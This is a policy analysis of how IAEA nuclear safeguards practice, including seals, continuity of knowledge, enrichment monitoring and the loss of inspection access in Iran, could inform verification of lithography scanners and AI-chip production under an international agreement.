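An enrichment operator can sometimes remove an IAEA seal after warning the agency and giving it time to object. The same arrangement would help with planned work on a scanner, but a scanner that fails unexpectedly is expensive to leave idle. At 200 exposures an hour, waiting two days for an inspector would lose 9,600 exposures, enough for 480 wafers with 20 EUV layers each. An electronic seal could let engineers start at once and record when the casing was open, but it wouldn't show inspectors what anyone did inside. A camera could show them more, but it would also film the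 toolmaker's most sensitive technology.

A better place for the seal might be an individual module, such as the projection optics. If engineers can do most repairs without opening the optics, a seal there would last longer than one on the outer casing. The seal would also help inspectors track the modules in the register of machines described earlier.

Even a perfect seal on a scanner's casing would not stop an operator from printing undeclared accelerators, because the reticle and wafers enter through the ports, as they would for a phone processor. Sealing a cylinder is useful because its contents stay the same while it is closed. Reticles and wafers move in and out of a working scanner all day, so the ports are a more useful boundary to monitor than the casing. They resemble the feed and withdrawal stations at an enrichment plant.

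The older French practice of holding material for inspection would be costly at a chip factory. One making 30,000 wafers a month could have nearly that many finished wafers waiting before each monthly visit. Sharing operating data, as at Georges Besse II, looks more promising.

If each scanner reported every ten minutes which reticle it was using, each of the undeclared batch's 20 visits to a scanner would appear in about 14 readings. An operator who knew the timing could divide the batch into lots of 25 wafers, which take seven and a half minutes each, and fit each lot between readings. Reporting every change of reticle would prevent this but would also reveal more about the factory's orders.

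Inspectors would still need to make surprise visits to check the data against the machine. The two hours' notice that works for a cascade is too long for a scanner, because staff could finish a small lot and remove its reticle within minutes. Inspectors would have to be in the building already, with the right to walk to a scanner immediately.

### Three owners of secrets

An inspection of one scanner could expose different trade secrets belonging to a Dutch toolmaker, a Taiwanese factory owner and an American chip designer.

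The toolmaker's position most resembles that of a centrifuge manufacturer. The toolmaker's main secrets are inside the machine's casing, where inspectors seldom need to look. Protecting these secrets also helps the agreement, because a leak could make it easier to build unregistered scanners. Covers, fixed routes for inspectors and drawings kept under joint seal would probably work well.

A factory owner would worry more about records, because inspectors need to know which wafers the scanner exposed and when. Those records could reveal how busy the factory is, how often it has to reprint a layer and how much each customer orders. The owner could reduce the risk by keeping detailed logs on site. The IAEA's guidance suggests that an inspector could review sensitive operating data there, with plant staff present. Some risk would remain, because an inspector who reads a production schedule will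 remember some of it.

Inspections pose the most difficult problem for the chip designer, because the circuit pattern on the reticle may be worth a great deal to a competitor and is also the evidence inspectors need to tell an accelerator from a phone processor. The operator of an enrichment plant can hide the rotor and still show inspectors the pipes. At a chip factory, inspectors would need to see the reticle itself, which would reveal the design. The designer may also be outside the country where the inspection takes place, so an agreement between the inspectorate, the factory owner and the local government could leave out the company most affected.

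The history of centrifuge inspections suggests that negotiators should allow plenty of time to agree on inspection terms. The Hexapartite states had their own centrifuge technology and mostly friendly relations, yet they needed two and a half years to reach agreement, after a decade of dispute. An agreement covering both American and Chinese chip factories would involve rivals with much more reason to suspect that inspectors are collecting secrets.

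### Stored machines and factory exits

Most of these difficulties disappear when a scanner is out of use. If it is shut down but still in the factory, inspectors can seal its wafer and reticle ports without interrupting production. They can also seal the casing, since engineers have little reason to open it. A scanner in storage is simpler still, because inspectors can seal its crates or the storeroom door once they have confirmed what is inside, much as they do with tails cylinders.

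Iran's centrifuges offer a precedent for storing machines under an agreement. According to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, Iran had more than 18,000 first-generation centrifuges installed in November 2013. All but 5,060 went into storage after the nuclear deal took effect in 2016, and Iran could take stored machines out to replace ones that failed. Scanner owners would probably want a similar right, because an idle machine is valuable for spare parts. They could notify inspectors before removing a module, and the inspectors could record where it went and reseal the rest. The 26 EUV machines that ASML lists as decommissioned would be good candidates for such storage.

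Cameras would also be useful at factory exits. Scanners leave rarely and slowly, so inspectors could check the recordings against a short list of declared moves without filming the production floor. IAEA guidance generally leaves out openings too small for a person or nuclear material to pass through, and a rule for scanners could leave out many ordinary doors too.

The camera has to cover exits large enough for a listed module, not just those large enough for a whole machine. An EUV scanner reportedly ships in about 250 crates, which would average about 700 kg each, so most could leave through an ordinary loading dock. Wafers are even easier to remove, since a few employees could carry the undeclared batch out through a staff entrance.

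## Continuity of knowledge and what happens when it breaks

After an inspector checks and seals a crate, their knowledge of its contents stays valid as long as nobody could have opened it. Safeguards inspectors call this continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets them rely on an earlier verification without repeating it. Seals and cameras help maintain the record, but it can be worthless even when they work perfectly, for example if the first measurement was wrong.

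### One cylinder and one broken seal

Suppose that in January inspectors weigh a cylinder at an enrichment plant, measure the enrichment and find 1.5 tonnes of uranium at 5%, which is one significant quantity. They seal the cylinder and write down the seal numbers. In July they check that the numbers match and that nobody has tampered with the seals. They can then use the January figure in the July accounts without reweighing the cylinder.

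Suppose one seal is cracked in July. A forklift may have hit it, and probably nothing is missing. But inspectors can no longer rely on the January figure for the cylinder's contents, so they have to weigh it and measure the enrichment again. If they find 1.5 tonnes at 5%, they attach a new seal and the record starts again from July.

The inspectors still don't know what happened to the cylinder between January and July. Somebody could have emptied it in March and refilled it in June with other uranium of the same enrichment. This hardly matters as long as the rest of the plant's uranium is also there, because kilograms of uranium enriched to 5% are interchangeable. The inspectors need to know the present quantity, and a new measurement gives them that even though the cylinder's history is lost.

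A backup reduces the number of new measurements needed. If accidents break 2% of seals a year, a store of 500 cylinders will have about ten broken seals. If a camera also watches each cylinder and fails 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will fail for only about one cylinder every two years. But a fire or a long power cut could disable many of these devices at once.

Inspectors are rarely certain that a record is unbroken. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, by researchers at Purdue University and two American national laboratories, treats continuity as a matter of confidence, which depends on factors such as the time since the last measurement, whether the data is authentic and how the equipment is known to fail.

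### An alarm with nothing left to check

In 2006 the IAEA approved a new model approach for centrifuge plants that relied more on instruments in the process area. Curtis (2009), in *The Problem with Continuity of Knowledge in Enrichment Plant Process Monitoring*, pointed out that even with better instruments, an alarm is of little use unless something holds or watches the abnormal material until inspectors arrive to check it.

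A monitor might register uranium enriched to 20% early on a Saturday, with inspectors arriving on Monday. If there were 10 kg of it, the operator could meanwhile have mixed it with 1,490 kg at 4.9% to produce an ordinary-looking cylinder at 5.0%. The inspectors would find nothing wrong in storage and couldn't tell whether the monitor had malfunctioned or the operator had diluted the uranium. Curtis thought it unclear what they could do next. Most of the proposed remedies involved arrays of cameras, or seals applied by the plant's own staff, and Curtis warned that these might also need a backup system.

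Wafers are easier to follow up than enriched uranium because they don't mix. If a monitor at a scanner detects an unexpected reticle, the 25 wafers in the lot are still separate objects with the pattern on them, and they probably have weeks of processing ahead. An agreement could require the operator to keep the lot in a locked store under a camera until an inspector has seen it.

The disruption from false alarms looks tolerable. A factory that starts 30,000 wafers a month, each with 20 EUV layers, sends lots through its EUV scanners 24,000 times a month. One false alarm per thousand would hold up 24 lots, or 600 wafers, which is 2% of the month's production. But the operator would have to set each lot aside before any inspector arrived, and an operator with something to hide might report that a machine had broken the wafers. Seals applied by plant staff have the same weakness.

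### Iran's centrifuge workshops

The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge in Iran about both centrifuges and uranium. The centrifuge case is the closer parallel to chipmaking because it concerns a workshop's output.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors monitored the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes (the cylinders that spin) and bellows (the flexible pieces that join sections of a longer rotor). The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes continuous monitoring of the workshops and the production equipment inside them. This was meant to verify that Iran used the equipment to make these parts only for activities the deal allowed. Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step in May 2019, a year after the United States withdrew, and stopped implementing them altogether on 23 February 2021.

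The cameras kept running for more than a year after that, but the IAEA could not view the recordings. The IAEA (2022) explained that it understood the data would stay in storage and be handed over to it if Iran returned to the deal. In principle this was a clever compromise, because the record could remain complete even while inspectors had no access to it.

In September 2021, inspectors examined four cameras from a centrifuge workshop and found one destroyed and another severely damaged (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing from the wreckage, leaving the surveillance record incomplete. According to the International Crisis Group, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Board of Governors that the agency's confidence in its continuity of knowledge had been declining and had recently fallen significantly further.

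In January 2022 inspectors sealed all the production machines at the Karaj workshop and removed its cameras, which ended production of rotor tubes and bellows there. Two days later they set up cameras at a new workshop in Esfahan, the IAEA reported. This is a useful precedent for scanners because inspectors sealed the machines that made a controlled product, not the product itself.

The arrangement ended in June 2022, when Iran asked the IAEA to remove its equipment. The IAEA (2022) reports that over three days it removed 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz, and a flow monitor at a heavy water plant.

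That month the IAEA (2022) acknowledged that, because of the missing data, it could not recover full knowledge of rotor and bellows production since February 2021. It still expected the remaining footage to at least let it test Iran's declarations for consistency. The Jewish Press (2022) reported that by September Grossi was warning that inspectors would first have to establish how complete and accurate the stored data was, and that considerable challenges would remain even then. Three years later the IAEA wrote that it would not be able to restore its knowledge of the production and inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows.

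The underlying problem is probably that a rotor leaving a workshop creates no shortage that anyone can measure afterwards. Inspectors could count every centrifuge Iran showed them, but they would have no reliable total to compare with the count. Before June 2025, they knew of 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges in Iran's three declared enrichment plants, but they did not know how many other centrifuges were stored elsewhere.

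The break in continuity of knowledge limited what analysts could estimate after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges. Yet for the first time in over 15 years, the Institute declined to estimate how fast Iran could make weapons-grade uranium, because it would have had to guess how many centrifuges Iran had made but not yet installed and how much enriched uranium was still available. The bombs also hit several workshops, but that did not show how many centrifuges the workshops had already made.

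### Iran's uranium after June 2025

The IAEA kept track of Iran's uranium for another four years, because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement continued after the deal lapsed. Inspectors were at the Fordow enrichment plant as late as 10 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran three days later, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

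The IAEA had good figures for Iran's enriched uranium just before the break. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg on 13 June. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

In September 2025 the IAEA declared that it had lost continuity of knowledge over the uranium too. It described the centrifuge record as beyond repair, but said the uranium problem "urgently needs to be addressed". The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2025) outlines the remedy, in which Iran reports what it has and inspectors verify the report. They would weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment and compare the result with the figures for 13 June.

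If inspectors found all of the declared stock, they could be confident that Iran had not diverted it, whatever had happened to it in the meantime. This would not rule out secret work with uranium that Iran had never declared. If 50 kg were missing, the shortage would stay in the accounts until somebody explained it. The bombing makes an innocent explanation more plausible than usual, because some cylinders may have burst or be under rubble.

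The IAEA has no earlier knowledge to recover at one Iranian plant. Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the attacks began. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

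Attempts to restart inspections have mostly failed. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and inspectors visited several undamaged sites before Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The IAEA asked to verify what was in the tunnels but did not get access. Further American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February.

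The IAEA reported in June that it could provide no information about the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, 2026). In September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). The agency concluded in a further report on 13 November that it still could not rule out diversion (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026).

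On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, rejected inspections again. He argued that the IAEA could not demand them while Iran was under threat and the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). By the start of December 2026, the break had lasted more than 17 months, compared with the IAEA's one-month goal for HEU.

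None of this is evidence that Iran has diverted uranium. The Times of Israel reported that Grossi spoke in June of a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still where it had been before the attacks. That may well be right, but safeguards are meant to make it unnecessary to rely on such impressions.

### What inspectors can know about a scanner

An inspector may know where a scanner is, whether it is still the same machine in the same configuration, and what it has printed. This distinction is inferred from nuclear practice. A gap in monitoring affects each kind of knowledge differently.

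After a gap in monitoring, an inspector can easily re-establish a machine's location by visiting the factory, finding the machine and reading its serial number. As with the uranium in the cylinder, this check depends on the present state, so the gap makes little difference.

The machine's configuration is harder to verify. Inspectors can compare the projection optics and other listed modules with the register and check any seals on them. They could also have the scanner print a test wafer to see whether its performance has changed. These checks establish the machine's current state, but not whether somebody removed the optics for a week, measured every mirror and put them back, or ran an upgrade and later reversed it. Somebody who removed the optics to copy them would still have the measurements after returning the originals.

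A scanner that has just exposed wafers for 10,000 accelerators looks the same as one that has exposed only phone processors. As with the production machines in Iran's rotor workshops, inspectors can find the scanner again after a break in monitoring, but its products may be gone.

Indirect evidence would help inspectors narrow down what happened during the gap. Scanners presumably count their own exposures for maintenance, and the factory has bills for electricity, chemicals and blank wafers. If the counters were accurate, inspectors could work out how many wafers the factory processed, but not which designs were on them. An undeclared reticle in the store would be strong evidence of a violation, but it would not show how many times the operator had used it.

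### Thirty days without data

In this example, a factory has ten EUV scanners, and inspectors have a trustworthy record of every wafer and reticle until all monitoring stops for 30 days. The example uses the earlier assumptions of 200 exposures an hour, 20 EUV layers, 62 dies per wafer, a 70% yield and two dies per accelerator. It also assumes that the scanners never stop and that the rest of the line keeps up.

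Checking the locations takes two days at five machines a day. If the register lists three modules per scanner, there are 30 modules to examine, which might take another week or two. After that, inspectors know where the machines are and what condition they are in. For the output, they can calculate only an upper limit:

$$\frac{10 \times 720 \times 200}{20} = 72{,}000 \text{ wafers}, \qquad 72{,}000 \times \frac{62 \times 0.70}{2} \approx 1.56 \text{ million accelerators}.$$

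An operator could hardly use all of this capacity in secret, because the factory's regular customers would notice that their chips had not arrived. But the batch of 10,000 accelerators considered earlier needs only 46 of the 7,200 available scanner-hours, or 0.6%, which no customer would notice.

However, the limit measures scanner capacity, not finished chips. If a wafer spends three months in the factory, none of the wafers started during the gap will be ready on day 31. Most of their layers will still be missing, so they are useless to anyone without another advanced factory to finish them. If the operator lists all 72,000 wafers and has disguised 461 accelerator wafers among them, inspectors need to examine about 470 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and they must be able to recognise the design from the layers already printed. If the operator has left the accelerator wafers off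 the list, inspectors have to search the building for them.

Up to 72,000 other wafers would have been finished and shipped during the gap. Inspectors know their numbers and at least two-thirds of their history. A half-made phone processor would be very hard to turn into an accelerator because its lowest layers already fix where the transistors are. If accelerators from this group disappear, the list of wafers will have a deficit that the operator has to account for.

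A gap becomes much more dangerous once it is longer than the time needed to make a wafer. The number of wafers that could start and finish unseen is at most

$$M = 2{,}400 \times \max(0,\; G - T),$$

where $G$ is the length of the gap in days, $T$ is the production time in days and 2,400 is the number of wafers that ten scanners can handle per day. An operator might shorten $T$ by giving the secret wafers priority over everything else, so the table includes an assumed 60 days as well as the usual 90.

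| Length of gap | Possible accelerators if a wafer takes 90 days | Possible accelerators if a wafer takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 0 |
| 90 days | 0 | 1.56 million |
| 100 days | 520,000 | 2.1 million |
| 180 days | 4.7 million | 6.2 million |

These figures are upper limits, but each day beyond the production time adds capacity for about 52,000 accelerators, more than five times the batch that the inspectors are trying to detect.

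The 30-day result depends heavily on the records from before the gap. If inspectors had only counted scanners, they would have no list of wafers in process and no history of reticles. An operator could then have started the undeclared wafers two months before the cameras stopped recording and shipped them during the gap.

### Recovering the record afterwards

After a gap in monitoring, inspectors can still find that uranium is missing. But if chips are started and finished during the gap, no scanners will be missing afterward, and no declared wafers will be missing if the operator brought in extra blanks.

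The best protection is to keep recording when inspectors lose access. Iran's cameras did this for a time, but in at least one case the only copy seems to have been kept beside the camera. A scanner's log of reticles and wafer numbers takes up far less space than video, so the machine could send an encrypted copy to storage outside the country. Neither the inspectorate nor the factory owner should be able to decrypt that copy alone. A government could still cut the connection, but if the entries were numbered in sequence, inspectors could later see whether any were missing.

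Without a stored log, inspectors could look for chips made during the gap. Suppose declared data centres contain a million accelerators, including 10,000 from the gap that have no entry in the production records. Checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This works only if every accelerator has an ID that is hard to forge. Otherwise the owner could copy a legitimate chip's ID, and inspectors would have to find both copies to notice.

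The owner might also claim that an unregistered accelerator was older than the agreement. Showing that the chip's design was newer than the agreement would disprove this. Small flaws in a reticle repeat on every die it prints, so a laboratory that had both the chip and a reticle from the factory might be able to match them.

A sensible violator would put the chips in a hidden cluster instead, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden clusters of this size. The search can therefore prove a violation but cannot clear the factory's owner. Iran could settle most of the question about its declared uranium enriched to 60% by showing inspectors the 440.9 kg. A chip factory's owner would have to show that certain chips do not exist, which even an honest owner cannot do.

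A monitoring gap therefore needs to end before anyone can finish a wafer during it. The seals at Karaj suggest a rule that if monitoring fails and the parties cannot restore it within 30 days, inspectors seal the scanners' wafer and reticle ports until they can. That limit would leave a margin even if a rushed wafer took only 60 days. The rule would work for broken equipment and for disputes in which both sides still want to keep the agreement, but not against a government that had already expelled the inspectors.

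## Using a declared facility for an undeclared product

An operator can break an agreement even while every seal and camera is working, by making an undeclared product on equipment that inspectors have counted and found in the right place. Safeguards specialists call this misuse, as distinct from diversion, in which declared material or a declared item goes missing.

The IAEA glossary gives a reactor as its example. The operator puts undeclared uranium targets into the core, where neutrons turn some of the uranium into plutonium. The operator later removes the targets, and all the declared fuel is still there.

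Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, misuse means undeclared production, processing or use of nuclear material at a declared site. Under the older item-specific agreements, it means using any listed item, including equipment, for a forbidden purpose. Negotiators writing a scanner agreement would do better to copy the older definition, because printing a forbidden chip would then be a violation whichever wafers the operator used.

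### Two kinds of misuse at an enrichment plant

An operator could feed undeclared uranium into the plant and make extra product at the usual enrichment, or enrich uranium above the declared maximum, perhaps to HEU. The IAEA's guidance for plant designers treats these as separate things to detect, and they leave different evidence. HEU is physically different from anything the plant should contain, but extra LEU is identical to declared LEU, so inspectors have to notice the quantity or where uranium was fed in or withdrawn.

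Chipmaking has the same division. A forbidden design differs from a permitted one, but a surplus copy of a permitted design does not.

### Inside the cascade hall

The unannounced visits to cascade halls are mainly a check for HEU. The 2009 figure of 4 to 14 visits a year dates from when the IAEA applied common criteria to each type of plant. The IAEA now tailors its approach to each state and sets the frequency of its checks in internal documents, so outsiders cannot look it up. Two identical plants in different countries may now get different numbers of visits. According to the 2019 guidance, the visits continue.

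A cascade designed for reactor fuel has too few stages to reach weapons grade in one pass. The operator therefore has to send the gas through several cascades in turn, which usually means connecting them in series. Inspectors compare the hall with their reference photographs, looking for new connections, pipes that leave the hall and equipment for adding or withdrawing uranium.

How much inspectors can see depends on the building. Durst and colleagues advise designers to label and colour-code the pipes, and to run them overhead or under removable covers so that an inspector can follow each one from end to end. They also advise against basements or other concealed spaces next to the hall. At newer plants, inspectors have used a laser instrument that records the layout in three dimensions. Having many valves and spare connections is convenient for the operator but makes a plant harder to verify.

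Inspectors making an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow plant on 21 January 2023 found modifications that Iran should have reported, according to Gulf News' *UN starts stricter checks after Iran boosts nuclear enrichment*. An unreported change gives inspectors something specific to ask about, though it doesn't prove that a plant is making an undeclared product.

Besides looking at the pipes, inspectors need to know what is in them, because an operator could collect LEU in cylinders and feed it through the same cascade again with little or no new pipework.

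### Measuring enrichment through a pipe

Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, and some of them pass through the pipe wall. A detector outside can count them. The pressure and temperature show how much gas of all kinds is in the pipe, and the two measurements together give the enrichment. The IAEA describes its Online Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) in these terms. In simplified form,

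$$x = c\,\frac{(R - R_d)\,T}{p},$$

where $x$ is the share of uranium-235, $R$ is the count rate, $R_d$ is the part of it that comes from uranium stuck to the pipe, $T$ is the absolute temperature, $p$ is the pressure and $c$ is a constant found by calibration.

Suppose gas enriched to 4% produces 100 counts a second and deposits add 20. Someone who didn't subtract the deposits' counts would calculate an enrichment of 4.8%. At the same pressure, gas at 20% would produce 500 counts, so even a rather inaccurate monitor can raise an alarm for HEU. The error matters more when the monitor has to check a precise limit. The IAEA installed OLEM at Natanz to verify that Iran stayed within 3.67%, and the same proportional error there would make uranium at that limit look like 4.4%.

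Deposits are a problem for the current monitor. Analysts can estimate their contribution and subtract it, but this takes expert time and makes the result less certain, according to PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026). PNNL has built a successor with two sets of detectors that face the pipe through different openings to measure the gas and the deposits separately. In January 2026 the prototype had worked in the laboratory and was about to begin several months of tests at an IAEA centre in Britain. The tests take months because the deposits have to build up first.

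Earlier monitors had other limits. Durst and colleagues describe a portable instrument and a permanently installed one called CEMO, both of which needed a new radiation source every two or three years. CEMO could do little more than indicate whether HEU was present, and it saw limited use in the field. Some approved monitors can't be used at every plant, for example because the pipes are too narrow. In 2019 the IAEA noted that the Capenhurst plant in England, on the same site as the IAEA centre according to Nuclear News' *Decommissioned enrichment plant gets second life as safeguards training center* (2024), had removed its CEMO and was awaiting a replacement. The gap probably mattered little because Britain already has nuclear weapons, but it would have been serious in a country suspected of wanting them.

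*On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (2014) says that OLEM drew on experience with both older instruments. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* explains that the device needs no radiation source and that its designers intended it for use outside the cascade halls. This placement avoids some secrecy problems. But inspectors must still be able to trace the pipe back to the cascade, or the operator could withdraw HEU through a pipe with no detector.

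Even a perfect enrichment monitor would not detect undeclared product made at the declared enrichment level. If the plant declares 4.5% and makes undeclared product at 4.5%, the reading is still 4.5%.

### Particles on a cloth

Inspectors have also taken swipe samples at enrichment plants since 1996. Small amounts of uranium hexafluoride escape when staff connect and disconnect equipment. The gas reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles that settle on nearby surfaces. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles.

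Swipe sampling works well against an operator who makes HEU over a weekend and dilutes it before inspectors arrive on Monday. Dilution changes the average enrichment in the cylinder, but particles that escaped beforehand keep the enrichment they had. Swipes are also easier to negotiate than gas samples. Durst and colleagues write that inspectors are seldom allowed to take gas samples in the cascade hall, so swipes are one substitute.

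Inspectors cannot tell from a particle how much HEU the plant made, and the particle may have arrived on somebody's shoes or on second-hand equipment. They usually have to treat it only as a reason to investigate.

### The argument against inspecting scanners

Someone who accepts all this could still argue that none of it helps with lithography:

1. The same scanner prints phone processors and AI accelerators.
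2. Printing one instead of the other leaves no distinct physical trace.
3. Inspecting the scanner therefore cannot reveal misuse.

A declared lithography scanner can be used to make undeclared chips. Centrifuge plants pose a similar problem because they can enrich uranium beyond the declared level, and inspectors have found ways to check what they produce. But switching a scanner to another product is faster and less visible. It requires only another reticle, the plate that carries the chip pattern, while converting a centrifuge cascade usually involves changing the pipework or passing the uranium through repeatedly.

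The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which also seems right for the scanner itself, because the pattern does not stay in the machine. A swipe of the machine might pick up traces of the light-sensitive film, but the factory uses similar films for both products. Engineers adjust the dose, focus and shape of the light for each layer, but those settings are stored in a file, and two designs made with the same process may have very similar settings.

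An inspector who examines only the scanner cannot tell whether it has printed an undeclared chip, but the objects that pass through it can provide evidence. The wafer carries the pattern permanently, the reticle exists before and after the exposure, and the scanner's control system has to identify both. An enrichment inspector likewise learns very little from the outside of a centrifuge and a lot from the pipes, gas and dust around it.

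In one respect, undeclared production is harder to detect at a chip fab than at an enrichment plant. Uranium particles tend to stay in the enrichment hall, where an inspector may find them months later. Wafers leave the fab in normal production, and an operator can carry a reticle out in a small box.

If inspectors follow AI chips from the factory onward, as Scher and Thiergart prefer, someone at the factory has to decide which chips count as AI chips. The reticle, the finished die or the record of exposures could take the place of an enrichment reading. The assessment of each is inferred from how the technology works.

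### The reticle

A forbidden design needs its own reticles. The accelerator in the earlier examples needs 20 for EUV and several dozen more for DUV. This set is a chip factory's closest equivalent to altered pipework at an enrichment plant, because the operator cannot make the product without it and has to keep it as long as production lasts.

The operator can put a false label on a plate, so inspectors would have to look at the pattern, though not at every circuit. A photograph of a full exposure field, 26 by 33 mm on the wafer, at a resolution equivalent to 10 micrometres would have about 8.6 million points, roughly as many as an ordinary phone photograph. Each point would span about 360 metal lines at the tightest spacing of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. On a suitable layer, the image should show large blocks of memory and repeated computing units, but the circuits inside them would be too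 blurred to make out.

Chip designers would have to give inspectors a block plan of every restricted design. Designers of phone processors would also have to accept coarse photographs of their reticles, since inspectors cannot find falsely declared reticles without looking at some correctly declared ones. This disclosure may be tolerable after a product goes on sale, because a competitor can then buy the chip and photograph it, but before then the block plan could be quite valuable.

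Inspectors could put the comparison inside a sealed instrument that reports only whether the reticle matches its declaration. Both governments would then have to trust the instrument. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar difficulty with re-running AI workloads on computers that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". An instrument that compares pictures is simpler than a data centre, but a state with much to lose would still worry about hidden functions.

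A verified reticle is strong evidence of what it can print but weaker evidence of what the factory has printed, because the operator could show inspectors one reticle and load another. A designer who knew how inspectors classify chips might also rearrange an accelerator's circuit blocks to make it look like another kind of chip. This would probably reduce performance somewhat, though a state might accept that.

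Reticle suppliers can't always provide an independent check, because large chipmakers make many of their own reticles. But very few companies make blank EUV plates, so an agreement could require that each blank be numbered and that the factory account for it. If 20 blanks were missing, inspectors would have reason to look for an undeclared set of reticles.

### The finished die

Inspectors could do a first check of a finished wafer by eye. By the formula used earlier, a wafer holds roughly 640 phone processors of about 100 square millimetres each, or 62 accelerator dies of 830 square millimetres each. A wafer labelled as phone processors but divided into 62 large rectangles would therefore arouse suspicion.

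Inspectors can't distinguish an accelerator from a large server processor or network chip by size alone. They could photograph the die through its back using infrared light, some of which passes through silicon. If the result were unclear, a laboratory could remove the die's layers one at a time and image each with an electron microscope, which destroys the die. Inspectors would probably combine many quick checks with a few slow ones, as they do for uranium cylinders.

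Inspectors should be careful with electrical tests. Chipmakers routinely disable parts of a die, either because the parts are faulty or to sell a cheaper version, so a test of the chip as sold could miss computing units that the owner knows how to switch back on. The physical layout is better evidence of what the chip could do.

The designer would have to supply a reference chip or a description, and the factory would have to let inspectors choose samples from everything it ships. Inspectors would then have about the best possible evidence on the dies they examine, but none on dies that never reached the inspection room. The evidence also comes late, because with the production times assumed earlier, the owner of a finished wafer is about two months from a working cluster, compared with five months at the first EUV exposure.

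Inspectors may also be able to use something like a swipe sample. With a 70% yield, an accelerator wafer has about 19 dies that fail their tests, and these carry the same pattern as the good ones. Whoever cuts up the wafers could keep one reject from each. Even if all 356,400 finished wafers carried large dies, a year's collection would weigh only about half a tonne. Inspectors could then check for false labels long after the products had left. They would need to watch some of the cutting, because the operator could otherwise put a phone die in the box for an accelerator wafer. The collection would also contain nothing from wafers that the operator had kept off the list.

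### The exposure record

A complete record would list the reticle, wafer, layer and time of every exposure. Only this option of the three covers quantity as well as design, and the record is available while the wafers are still in the factory. This option would also require the factory owner to disclose the most, because the record shows each customer's orders. The toolmaker would have to explain how the scanner produces the record and help inspectors protect it.

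On its own, the record is the least trustworthy of the three because it comes from a machine that the operator controls, and Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheaters would be well-resourced states. A scanner might record a reticle's number correctly without detecting that the reticle has the wrong pattern. ASML could perhaps build tamper-resistant recording into new scanners, but older DUV machines would need modification, and their owners would have to allow it.

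IAEA guidance suggests that inspectors may not need to authenticate every sensor at an enrichment plant, because they can place more trust in operator data that agrees with an authenticated source. At a chip factory, inspectors might install their own counter at the wafer port and their own camera for reticles, then check the rest of the record against them. The guidance also warns against collecting more data than anyone can review. A factory making 360,000 wafers a year with 20 EUV layers each would produce 7.2 million EUV entries, so software would have to do most of the checking.

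Staff could also help reveal a forbidden design, because the operator could not hide one without involving some of the people who make reticles, run the line, test wafers and package chips. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for claims about chip production. This seems more convincing for a company acting alone than for a government that can punish its citizens for talking.

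### A graphics chip for games and AI

Nvidia has sold the same AD102 die in its GeForce RTX 4090 card for gamers and its L40S accelerator for data centres. The reticles and exposures for the two products can be identical, so an inspector at the factory could identify the die and still not know what anyone would use it for.

At 16-bit precision, the gaming card is roughly a sixth as fast as an H100. A batch of 60,000 would therefore have the nominal computing power of 10,000 H100s. It would be less useful for training because the cards have less memory and slower connections between them, but a state short of better chips might still want it.

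Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to class certain chips as AI chips and exclude others, as American export controls do. Excluding every gaming card would leave a large gap, while tracking each one to its owner's home would be expensive and intrusive. A rule in the IAEA glossary might help. A state can ask to exempt limited quantities of nuclear material from safeguards, but the exemption has to end if anyone is going to process or store it together with safeguarded material.

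Inspectors could similarly count all AD102 dies at the factory but exempt the cards sold to gamers. The exemption would end when someone gathered about 96 cards in one place, which would reach the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for an undeclared cluster. Wholesalers would have to report large orders, but a patient buyer could still divide the purchase among many shops. Inspectors could get a reliable total at the factory, but the violation would happen after the cards were sold.

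### An accelerator split into chiplets

An accelerator can be made from chiplets, small dies that work together in one package, instead of large dies. AMD's MI300X spreads its main computing circuits over eight chiplets. A designer could divide each of the two 830-square-millimetre dies in the earlier example into eight, giving 16 chiplets per accelerator.

Each chiplet would then be about the size of a phone processor, so counting rectangles on the wafer would no longer help. Splitting the design would even save wafers. If defects fall at random and 70% of the large dies work, the share of working chiplets is

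$$0.70^{1/8} \approx 0.956.$$

About 616 chiplets fit on a wafer, so 10,000 accelerators would take around 272 wafers instead of 461. The real saving would be smaller because the chiplets need extra area for the connections between them.

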